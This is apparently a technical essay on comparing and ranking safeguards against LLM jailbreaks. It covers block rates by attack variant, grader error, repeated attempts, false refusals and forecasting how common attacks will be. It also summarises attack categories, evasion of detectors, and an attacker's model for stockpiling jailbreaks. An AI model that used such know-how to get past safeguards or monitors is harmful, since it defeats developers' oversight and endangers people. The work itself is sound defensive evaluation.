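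Merging groups leaves expected protection unchanged if each attack is weighted by how often it is used, both within its group and overall. Testers rarely know how common individual attacks are, so they tend to weight them equally, and the grouping then becomes an unstated forecast of how common each attack will be. Worst-case protection depends on the grouping even when the frequencies are known exactly, because merging averages the lowest scores with higher ones. For example, Prompt Guard's worst case is 41% with 16 separate attacks and 58.5% with five technique groups.

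The type of harm can matter as much as the technique. On Llama 3.1, the attack with the highest overall success rate succeeded every time in several milder categories but never on questions about terrorist content. The translation attack worked on 40% of those. Many of the milder questions hardly needed a jailbreak. Across the nine models, plain questions about undisclosed use of AI succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 3% for illegal activities. A developer worried about weapons should therefore measure block rates on requests about weapons.

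A reasonable procedure, which none of these studies tests, would start by grouping attacks by technique and type of harm. Testers would split a group if any candidate safeguard performs clearly better on some attacks in it than on others, and merge groups if every candidate performs about as well on one as on another. They could form the groups using half of the test requests and check them on the other half, so that chance differences do not create new variants.

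### No safeguard is best against everything

Two other large comparisons are *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026). In all four studies, some safeguards did well on average but had serious gaps.

| Study | Attacks | Safeguards | Models | Example of an uneven profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 17 | 8 | 9 | With Prompt Guard, scripts succeed 0% of the time and rewriting by another model 59% |
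| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 9 | 49 | With paraphrasing, random search succeeds 5% of the time and a rewording attack 15% |
| Luo and Han | 19 | 15 | 9 | With Llama Guard 3, an optimised template succeeds on 4–6% of requests and a disguised request on 97% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 10 | The activity monitor removes at least 96% of successes for 11 attacks, but 32–46% for a multi-turn attack |

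Shen and colleagues built 12 safeguards and benchmarked nine. Averaged over all attacks and models, 12% of attempts succeeded with no safeguard. Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the user's message before it reaches the main model, had the lowest average success rate, at 4%. SelfDefense averaged 5%, but it did better than paraphrasing against the rewording attack (6% success compared with 15%) and worse against random search (15% compared with 5%). If those were the only two attacks, paraphrasing would have the higher expected protection unless the rewording attack made up more than about 53% of attempts.

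Luo and Han first dropped the safeguards that most worsened answers to ordinary questions, then tested the rest against five representative attacks on two models. They also tested combinations of safeguards, each of which can have its own row in the table. They chose the five attacks for their success on models without added safeguards, so they may have missed attacks that are weak in general but effective against one particular filter. They acknowledge this and explain that testing every attack against every safeguard would have required too many resources.

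Each row of the table describes a safeguard on a particular model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a system that rewrites harmful answers prevented 65% of the multi-turn attack's successes on a Mistral model but under 2% on a Llama model, so a developer cannot safely copy block rates from someone else's system.

The studies also don't all measure the same quantity. Xu and colleagues report the relative reduction in attack success, (a − b) / a, where a is the success rate before adding the safeguard and b is the rate afterwards. Luo and Han average the same ratio over attacks. Suppose attack 1 succeeds 80% of the time, attack 2 succeeds 10% of the time, and the two are equally common. Safeguard X halves the success rate of attack 1 but doesn't affect attack 2, while safeguard Y stops attack 2 entirely but doesn't affect attack 1. The average relative reduction is 25% for X and 50% for Y, but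 over 100 attempts of each attack, X prevents 40 successes and Y prevents 10. To rank safeguards by expected protection, developers need the success rates themselves, before and after adding each safeguard, because the difference between them is the safeguard's marginal protection.

Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Luo and Han also checked their recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the combinations still cut attack success by 85–100%. Luo and Han avoided the strongest proprietary models partly because almost no attack succeeded in pilot runs. The published numbers are therefore more useful for showing how profiles differ than for estimating the risk from a leading system in late 2026.

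### One attack with many settings

A single named attack has many variants, because an attacker can choose settings such as the template, the number of rounds or the degree of encoding. Success can vary greatly between these settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers publish two measures of this variation alongside the usual success rate.

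The Variant Sensitivity Measure is (best − mean) / best, where best and mean are the highest and average success rates across the settings tested. It is 0 when every setting works equally well, and close to 1 when the best setting works far better than the average. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. It can be higher than the best setting's success rate, because different settings can succeed on different requests.

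Maple and colleagues tested an encoding attack with 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%, which gives a Variant Sensitivity Measure of 0.80. Union Coverage was 100%. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer because the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, but Union Coverage was 43%. An attack that works by repeated rewriting was less sensitive to its settings. On Mistral-7B, its best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and its average setting on 40%, with Union Coverage of 88%.

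The right figure for the table of block rates depends on how attackers choose their settings. Mistral-7B blocks the encoding attack 84% of the time if attackers choose settings at random, 19% if they know the best setting, and 0% if they try all 36 on every request.

Both measures also depend on which settings the researchers include. Adding 36 useless settings to the Mistral-7B test would halve the mean and raise the Variant Sensitivity Measure from 0.80 to 0.90, although the threat would be the same. Adding settings can raise Union Coverage but can't lower it. Each setting gave the attacker another try at each request, so the extra tries may explain some of the gap between 81% and 100%. Running the best setting 36 times would have separated the effect of extra tries from the effect of varying the settings.

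### Mistakes by the grader

A person or, more often, another language model has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded eight attacks on three models in several ways. Translation attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when the grader counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. This moved them from first to last among the eight attacks. On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

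Language models also disagree with each other as graders. Shen and colleagues compared three and found agreement between 0.41 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Luo and Han labeled replies themselves and compared four graders with those labels. The best grader matched their labels on 82% of replies from unprotected models and 90% of replies from protected ones, in a sample that deliberately included difficult cases.

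Such errors matter most when safeguards are good. Suppose a grader catches every real success but also counts 5% of failures as successes. A safeguard that lets through 1% of attacks will appear to let through 6.0%, and one that lets through 3% will appear to let through 7.9%. A threefold difference now looks small, and a slightly higher error rate on the first safeguard's replies could reverse the order. If testers label a sample of replies by hand, they can correct the rate:

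true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Testers need to estimate both separately for each attack variant, because a grader that handles English scripts well may do badly on translations.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at 1% per attempt, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

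Real attempts are rarely independent. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and 2.7% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 89% of the requests would be expected to succeed at least once in 80 attempts, but only 9% did. Those nine requests must have worked about 30% of the time on average. Testers therefore have to measure success within N attempts directly instead of calculating it from the average success rate.

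The distinction can change a ranking. If safeguard X lets through 2% of attempts on every request, it blocks 98% of single attempts, but an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds on 64% of requests. If safeguard Y always fails on 5% of requests and never fails on the rest, it blocks 95% of requests whether the attacker makes one attempt or 50. Luo and Han's data contain a milder case. Against disguised requests, the filter gpt-oss-safeguard let through 5.7% in an average run of three attempts, and the filter WildGuard let through 6.8%. Within 36 attempts, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 26% and WildGuard 23%. The order also reversed on the second model they tested.

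More attempts also give the grader more chances to be wrong. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, 64% of requests would show at least one false success in 20 attempts, even if the safeguard never failed. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded 50% of the time within 100 attempts, far above Luo and Han's 9% within 80. The two studies also used different requests, graders and model settings. An informal check by hand lowered the 50% figure to 42%, so grading errors probably explain only some of the gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of this kind.

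In the 36-attempt test, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard differed by only three requests out of 100, which could easily be luck. Even zero successful attacks in 100 independent tests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Testers would need about 2,300 independent attempts for each safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% success rate, by the usual statistical standard. Repeated attempts at the same few requests are not independent. Testing both safeguards on the same requests helps, because neither benefits from an easier set.

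Small samples also limit how finely testers can divide attacks. If they spread a thousand tests of one safeguard over 50 variants, each variant gets only 20. The lowest of 50 noisy estimates will usually be too low, so splitting attacks too finely distorts the estimate of worst-case protection more than the estimate of average protection.

### False refusals at the same setting

A filter usually gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The threshold a developer uses is the filter's operating point. The block rates and the false refusal rate have to be measured at the same operating point, or the table will describe a safeguard that nobody can deploy. The threshold also has to be the same in every column, unless the filter can detect which variant it is facing.

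A fair comparison of filters sets a limit on false refusals, adjusts every candidate to meet it, and then measures block rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that filter P blocks 90% of attacks with 2% false refusals, and filter Q blocks 85% with 0.5%. A developer who can accept at most 0.5% false refusals would have to give P a higher threshold for blocking. If P then blocks only 80% of attacks, Q is the better choice for that developer.

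Luo and Han's results show why one measure of a safeguard's side effects may not be enough. On GPT-5.4-mini, their most protective combination cut the attack success rate to zero and refused 7.6% of 250 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. A lighter combination cut the attack success rate by 90% and refused 1.2% of those requests. But on a general test of answer quality, the lighter combination lowered the score by 6.3%, while the most protective one raised it by 1.4%. Since few ordinary users send borderline requests, a developer should also measure false refusals on a sample of its own harmless traffic.

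### How hard the attacker tries

This table differs from a table of titres mainly because a block rate depends on the attacker's effort. A titre is a property of a virus and a serum, so repeating the test only makes the estimate more precise, whereas giving an attacker more attempts changes the block rate itself. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the disguise attack in Luo and Han's study succeeded on 16% of requests in an average run of three attempts and on 60% within 36 attempts.

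Every column therefore needs a stated level of effort, covering how many attempts the attacker gets, how much computing power they have, and what they know about the safeguard, including whether they can adapt the attack to it. A developer could give the same variant one column for casual users who try once and another for persistent attackers who try a hundred times. Separate columns would also measure account monitoring more fairly, since it does little against a single attempt but may cut off a persistent attacker long before the hundredth.

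## Forecasting how common each attack variant will be

To calculate expected protection from a table of block rates, a developer needs to forecast each variant's share of attacks while the safeguard is in use. This requires dated records of past attacks, sorted into the same variants as the table. The developer must also decide what counts as one attack.

### Attempts, attackers or harmful outcomes

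Influenza surveillance mostly counts infections. An AI developer can count attempts, the people who make them, or the harmful answers they obtain, and a variant's share can differ widely depending on which is counted. In an invented example, one persistent attacker sends 9,000 encoded requests in a month, 90 people each try role-play ten times, and ten people each try translation ten times. Encoded requests then make up 90% of the attempts but come from about 1% of the people.

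| Variant | Attackers | Attempts | Success per attempt | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 1 (1%) | 9,000 (90%) | 0.1% | 9 (30%) |
| Role-play | 90 (89%) | 900 (9%) | 1% | 9 (30%) |
| Translation | 10 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 12% | 12 (40%) |

Encoding ranks first when variants are counted by attempts, role-play when they are counted by attackers, and translation when they are counted by outcomes. If the persistent attacker gives up, role-play rises from 9% to 90% of attempts, even though nobody else has changed their behaviour.

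Real traffic can be this lopsided. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five companies that secretly used its Claude models to train their own, a practice called illicit distillation. One company accounted for 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges, although the figures cover different periods for different companies. Counting accounts instead of exchanges would not have solved the problem. Anthropic had earlier traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI laboratories, as reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation campaigns differ from ordinary jailbreaking, but a jailbreaker can also open many accounts.

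How to count each attack variant depends on how testers measured the block rates. If they measured single attempts, each variant's weight should be its share of attempts. If they measured whether an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts, the weight should be its share of attackers, or more exactly of attackers' separate goals.

Data on harmful outcomes must be used more carefully because it already reflects the existing safeguards. Translation ranks first in the last column partly because the current system stops it least often. A developer who wants to add a safeguard can use outcome shares if they have measured what fraction of currently successful attacks it would stop. Combining these shares with ordinary block rates would count the existing safeguards twice.

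### What each source of data misses

A provider's logs are the closest equivalent to influenza surveillance, but privacy rules usually prevent outside researchers from seeing them. Other sources provide some of the missing information.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage logs | Dated attempts on the real system | Attacks that nobody recognises, and links between one person's accounts |
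| Public chat logs | Dated conversations that anyone can study | People who use other services or avoid public logging |
| Provider threat reports | Investigated attackers and their aims | Routine misuse and undetected attackers |
| Public jailbreak collections | When a prompt appeared, and sometimes its popularity | How often people use it, and prompts that stay private |
| Bounty submissions | Strong attacks on deployed safeguards | How common those attacks are among other users |

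*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), the largest study of public logs, examined 2.2 million conversations and classed about 5% as jailbreaks, a third of them successful. These figures depend heavily on the study's definition of a jailbreak, which relied on automatic toxicity scores. A conversation was a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the system's text scored as toxic, and a failed one if only the user's did. Swearing at a chatbot can therefore count as a failed jailbreak, while a polite request that extracts dangerous chemistry counts as normal.

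Public logs also make it hard to count people. WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. One person can have several addresses, and several people can share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which covers WildChat data up to July 2025, reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. Its main analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity. A forecaster who treated the spikes as ordinary use might mistake one automated script for a new trend.

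Threat reports describe real attackers in detail, but providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. According to its page *Threat Intelligence*, investigators find cases through detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public information, so an attacker who avoids all four will not appear in the reports.

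Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find weaknesses, so their submissions tend to be stronger than everyday attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembles 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, government testers and academic papers, and 19 of them use ciphers. In a contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), by contrast, participants used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51% of their dialogues, and encoding had the lowest success rate of the main groups of techniques, at 9.4%. Weights based on the expert collection would greatly favour safeguards against ciphers, which may be sensible against skilled attackers but not against everyone else.

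Surveys can reach people whose attempts never enter a research dataset. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of the chatbot users surveyed had deliberately tried a jailbreak, many of them to explore the system's limits or amuse themselves. This figure helps estimate how many people try jailbreaks, but not how common each variant is.

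### A ten-month record of changing jailbreaks

To study how jailbreaks change, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built a dated collection running from late February to late December 2023. It combines real material with simulated use:

| Part of the dataset | Number | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Popular jailbreaks | 3,000 | Simulated daily use of 76 real prompts from the website JailbreakChat |
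| Other jailbreaks | 900 | Real, dated posts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites |
| Harmless requests | 19,650 | Real WildChat conversations |

JailbreakChat let visitors vote prompts up or down. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and estimated each prompt's net votes for the days in between. They then simulated ten uses a day, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. Novices picked prompts in proportion to each prompt's total net votes, since popular prompts are easy to find, while experienced users picked them in proportion to how fast a prompt's votes were rising.

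The even split between novices and experienced users is an assumption, and it affects how fast the mix changes. Suppose an old prompt has 900 net votes and gains two a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 18 a day. Novices would choose the old prompt 90% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so with an even split each prompt gets half of the simulated uses. If 80% of real users were novices, the old prompt would get 74% of uses.

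Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 forum prompts labelled as jailbreaks. They removed duplicates, harmless prompts, and stories written to produce explicit content, keeping only jailbreaks that fit in a single message and weren't tied to one particular request. Most had no harmful request attached, so the researchers added one from a separate list. Even the 900 real jailbreaks are therefore mostly real templates with artificial requests, and we can't tell from them which harms people were seeking.

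Over the ten months, different prompts came to dominate the daily sample, then lost share as others arrived. Piet and colleagues added each prompt to the dataset on the day it received the most net votes and discarded its earlier votes. This is reasonable for testing a detector, but it removes a new jailbreak's early growth, which a forecaster would most want to see.

A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed more jailbreaks over time. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Because a fixed detector always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the decline must have come from a change in the mix of prompts, including the arrival of new ones. Similarly, a vaccine's overall protection can fall when the mix of circulating strains changes, even if its protection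 against each strain stays the same.

Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for new requests solved most of the problem. Over the whole test, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a version retrained with correct labels, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%. Self-training needed enough human-labelled data to start with. When the detector started with only one week of that data, and the limit on false alarms was loosened to 0.3%, monthly self-training caught 95.6%, almost the same as no retraining (95.5%).

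Self-training also failed on attacks unlike the old ones. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one attack and 14% of the other. A second system, which swaps other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks whether a model answers them, caught 51% and 79%. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks.

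Retraining worked because the drift was slow, which may not be true elsewhere. The attackers in this dataset did not adapt to the detector, the dataset leaves out long conversations, and 2023 was an early and unusual year for jailbreaking.

### Newer measurements

More recent data mostly cover attacks similar to jailbreaking rather than jailbreaking itself. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes 30,552 distinct prompt injections dated between September 2025 and September 2026. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page or document to redirect an AI system that reads it. *BrowseSafe++* counts each injection once, on the date it was first seen, and records which combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal are new each quarter. These counts measure how fast new attacks arrive, but they can't be used directly as frequencies because an injection that appears a thousand times is counted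 the same as one that appears once.

Another approach is to measure how long an attack stays in circulation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified web pages that contained injections in October 2025 and checked archived copies from about three, six and twelve months earlier. In tests, the injections succeeded in five of 800 trials (0.6%) on closed commercial models and 50 of 1,200 (4.2%) on small models. An attack can evidently be common without being much of a threat to a leading system.

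*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best recent counts of harmful aims. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About 67% of the accounts sought help developing malware. Only 6.5% sought help moving through a network after breaking in, and this made up 0.7% of all the actions, so here too the share depends on whether we count accounts or actions.

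The most common techniques changed little between the two halves of the year, but the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavier users. Their categories describe what attackers wanted done, not how they got past the safeguards, so the categories could help weight types of harm but not jailbreak techniques.

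### From no change to a reserve for new variants

The simplest forecast is that each variant's share of attacks will be the same next quarter as this quarter. Some evidence supports this. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still in circulation in 2026. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed broadly stable over time, and argue that this challenges the idea of an endless arms race. But stable complexity doesn't imply stable shares, because two equally complex attacks can need different safeguards.

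A developer with several dated counts can instead extrapolate recent growth, using the same formula as for influenza clades, but this requires a lot of data. Suppose a variant rises from 20 of 1,000 recorded attacks in one month to 40 of 1,000 in the next. If the ratio of its share to the combined share of all other variants keeps growing at that rate, the variant will make up about 75% of attacks six months later. But because counts of 20 and 40 are small, chance makes the growth rate very uncertain, and an approximate 95% range for the forecast runs from 10% to 99%.

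A jailbreak's frequency can also change faster than a smooth curve predicts. A popular post can spread it within hours, a fix can make it useless, and a new safeguard may push attackers towards other variants. New models can also cause sudden changes. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that when it released a model during one of the distillation campaigns, the company running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Jailbreaks may not transfer to a new model as easily as traffic does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on all twelve models tested. Reliable prompts carried over more often between models built on the same base model. A jailbreak's growth on an old model is therefore weak evidence of how common it will be on a successor with a new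 base model.

Experts can take account of such events before they appear in the counts. A developer could ask several people who study jailbreaks to estimate each variant's share independently, average their answers, and record whose estimates were accurate. A prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the result, would combine traders' estimates into prices. Both ideas rest on general reasoning, not on tests with jailbreaks. A market seems harder to run. Someone would have to publish trustworthy counts to settle the contracts, attackers might learn from public prices which attacks traders expect to work, and a trader could send thousands of cheap attempts to raise a variant's count and win a bet.

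None of these methods automatically reserves a share for variants that nobody has seen. To set that share, a developer can calculate what fraction of attacks in each past quarter belonged to new variants, and use a typical value. Without a long history, it can use the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of variants seen exactly once by the total number of attacks. If 30 variants each appear once among 1,000 attacks, the reserve is 3%. This estimate assumes future attacks come from the same pool as past ones, so it will be too low when attackers are inventing new methods. The developer then scales down the shares of known variants in proportion. With a 10% reserve, a variant forecast at 50% becomes 45%.

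The reserve also needs a block rate, which results on familiar attacks predict poorly. A detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) was 100% accurate when researchers split the data at random, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a similar gap for software that detects network intrusions. Two detectors caught over 99% of later examples from families they had trained on, but on average only 70% and 37% of attacks from a withheld family. The rates for the two automated attacks in the study by Piet and colleagues were lower still, at 10% and 14%. Because these results vary so much, a developer should withhold whole variants and measure each candidate safeguard separately instead of assuming one figure for all.

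### Testing a forecast against no change

A forecast is worth using only if it beats the assumption of no change. To check this, a forecaster goes back to an earlier date, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what followed. One common measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and actual shares. The forecast's skill is:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of no change)

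A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that does no better than no change has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. Here is an invented example for one quarter:

| | Role-play | Encoding | Long conversation | New variants | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.0338 |
| Growth forecast with a reserve | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.0038 |
| Actual shares | 45% | 30% | 18% | 7% | |

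The growth forecast has a skill of 0.89, partly because it includes a reserve that the no-change forecast lacks. Giving the no-change forecast the same 5% reserve lowers its error to about 0.022 and the growth forecast's skill to 0.83, so most of the improvement in this example comes from predicting growth. A result from one quarter could easily be luck, so a developer would want to repeat the test over many starting dates.

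The training data must be older than the test data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists training on samples newer than the test samples as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. A random split can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets. In the random split of the prompt injection data, 70% of the test examples shared their first 50 characters with a training example. Forecasters can also introduce hindsight by defining the variants after seeing which ones became important.

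Large forecasting errors sometimes do no harm. In the first example of two safeguards, A has higher expected protection than B whenever the common variant makes up more than about 69% of attacks. Forecasting 90% when the truth is 75% still leads to the right choice, while forecasting 72% when the truth is 66% leads to the wrong one despite the smaller error. A comparison of forecasting methods is therefore more useful if it records how often each method would have led to the better safeguard, as well as how close its forecast shares were to the true ones.

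### Attacks missing from the record

Influenza surveillance misses many cases because many sick people never take a test, but a standard test usually detects a clade whether or not the vaccine protects against it. With AI systems, the tool that records attacks is often the safeguard itself or something similar to it, so the attacks it handles worst are the most likely to be missing from the record.

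Suppose attackers make 500 attempts with variant X and 500 with variant Y, and the developer's detector recognises 90% of X and 30% of Y. The log then contains 450 attempts with X and 150 with Y, so X appears to make up 75% of attacks when its true share is 50%. If engineers raise detection of Y to 60% and attackers make the same attempts again, the log contains 300 attempts with Y and Y's share rises from 25% to 40%, which looks like rapid growth. Ranking safeguards by these shares also favours candidates that resemble the current detector, because the variants it recognises best get most of the weight.

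Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct the shares, since 450/0.9 and 150/0.3 are both 500. But a developer can only do this for variants it knows about, and a variant with no recorded attacks would stay at zero. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well the detector works in practice.

Reviewers could check a random sample of conversations that the detector did not flag, but successful attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a missed attack, they would have to check 100,000 to find about ten. Piet and colleagues used a method that required less reading by hand to clean their WildChat data. They had a model answer each request, used a moderation tool to flag toxic answers, and read the 1,200 flagged cases themselves. They found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 requests, or about 0.3%. The search would have missed any jailbreak that did not produce a flagged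 answer.

Some misuse is hard to recognise even when someone reads it. In September 2026 Anthropic described a network of fake dating apps whose Claude-run characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. On the victims' side, the security company Sophos warns in its *AI Security Report 2026* that the records left by a cyberattack often show no sign of AI assistance, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove.

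### Jailbreaks saved for better models

An attack can also be missing because the attacker who found it has not used it yet. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and must decide when to use it. Waiting is risky because the developer may fix the weakness, but a later, more capable model could do more valuable work for the attacker.

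Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, and a model's capability doubles every τ months. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so an attack worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is therefore:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

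Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The attacker gains by waiting if the jailbreak's half-life, h, is more than about 0.69 times τ. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. With that value, the attacker should wait whenever the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value compared with using it now |
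|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

The result depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured for private jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, which would imply a wait of almost seven years. Jailbreaks may be much shorter-lived, since few prompts in the study described earlier worked reliably on all twelve models. But an attacker might save a general technique and rewrite the prompt for each new model.

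The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering new attacks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence and notes that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. If using a jailbreak did not make a fix more likely, attackers would have little reason to hold it back, because they could use it both now and later. The model leaves out attackers who need money this month and those who use a jailbreak so sparingly that nobody notices. The assumption about value could be wrong in either direction, since value might level off or grow faster with each doubling.

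An absence of observed attacks is hard to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and noted that they have stronger safeguards. Good safeguards could explain this, but so could undetected attacks or attackers who are still waiting.

The main consequence for forecasting is that saved jailbreaks could appear together. If several attackers are waiting for the same jump in capability, they could respond to a new model by using attacks they found over many months. A developer could therefore reserve a larger share of the forecast for unseen variants just after a major release, especially for harms that attract patient and well-funded attackers. An estimate of that share based on past quarters without such a release would be too low.

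## Computing the ranking, with a worked example

Once a developer has a table of block rates and a forecast, the ranking takes one line of arithmetic per safeguard. In this invented example, the developer compares safeguards X, Y and Z and forecasts that 60% of attacks will use variant A, 30% variant B and 10% variant C.

| Safeguard | Blocks of A | Blocks of B | Blocks of C | Expected protection | Worst-case protection |
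|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 90% | 20% | 86.0% | 20% |
| Y | 80% | 75% | 70% | 77.5% | 70% |
| Z | 55% | 60% | 95% | 60.5% | 55% |

X's expected protection is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.860. Out of 1,000 attacks, X would let through 140, Y 225 and Z 395, provided attackers don't change their methods in response to the safeguard. Ranking by the worst case gives the order Y, Z, X.

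### When some attacks do more harm

Expected protection treats all successful attacks as equally bad. Suppose attackers use A and B mostly for petty fraud and C mostly for weapons, so that a success with C does more harm. The developer can multiply each variant's frequency by its harm before averaging:

weighted protection = Σ(frequency × harm × block rate) / Σ(frequency × harm)

Here Σ means adding up over the variants. The result is the share of the potential harm that a safeguard prevents.

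| Harm of C compared with A and B | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.605 |
| 5 times | 0.671 | 0.754 | 0.704 |
| 10 times | 0.547 | 0.739 | 0.768 |

If C does ten times as much harm as the others, the original order reverses, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. X ranks first if C does less than 2.7 times as much harm as the others, Y ranks first between 2.7 and 7.8 times, and Z ranks first above that. The developer therefore only needs to know which of these ranges C's harm falls in.

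*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) weights a jailbreak's severity by how likely someone is to act on the harmful answer, because the answer does damage only if someone does. Suppose everyone who gets an answer through A or B uses it, but only one in five people can use an answer obtained through C. An answer through C then counts as twice as harmful as the others instead of ten times, and X would rank first again.

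### Using a severity scale for the weights

Few developers can measure the harm from an average successful attack, but they can grade it. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
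- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless database example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

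The level numbers would make poor weights, because Anthropic intends the bands to be "exponential rather than linear", with each level several times more serious than the one below. A developer could instead choose a multiplier for each step, but "several" covers a wide range. Suppose A and B are at one level and C is one level higher. X ranks first with a multiplier of 2, Y with any whole number from 3 to 7, and Z with 8 or more. If C is two levels higher, a multiplier of 3 makes it nine times as harmful as A or B and puts Z first.

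The scale also measures some things that the forecast already includes. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability affect how many people will use a jailbreak, so an easily found technique would get extra weight twice, for its frequency and for its grade. Because assessors add the scores, a public technique with a modest capability gain can get the same total as a secret one with a larger gain. Capability gain comes closest to the harm per successful attack that the formula needs.

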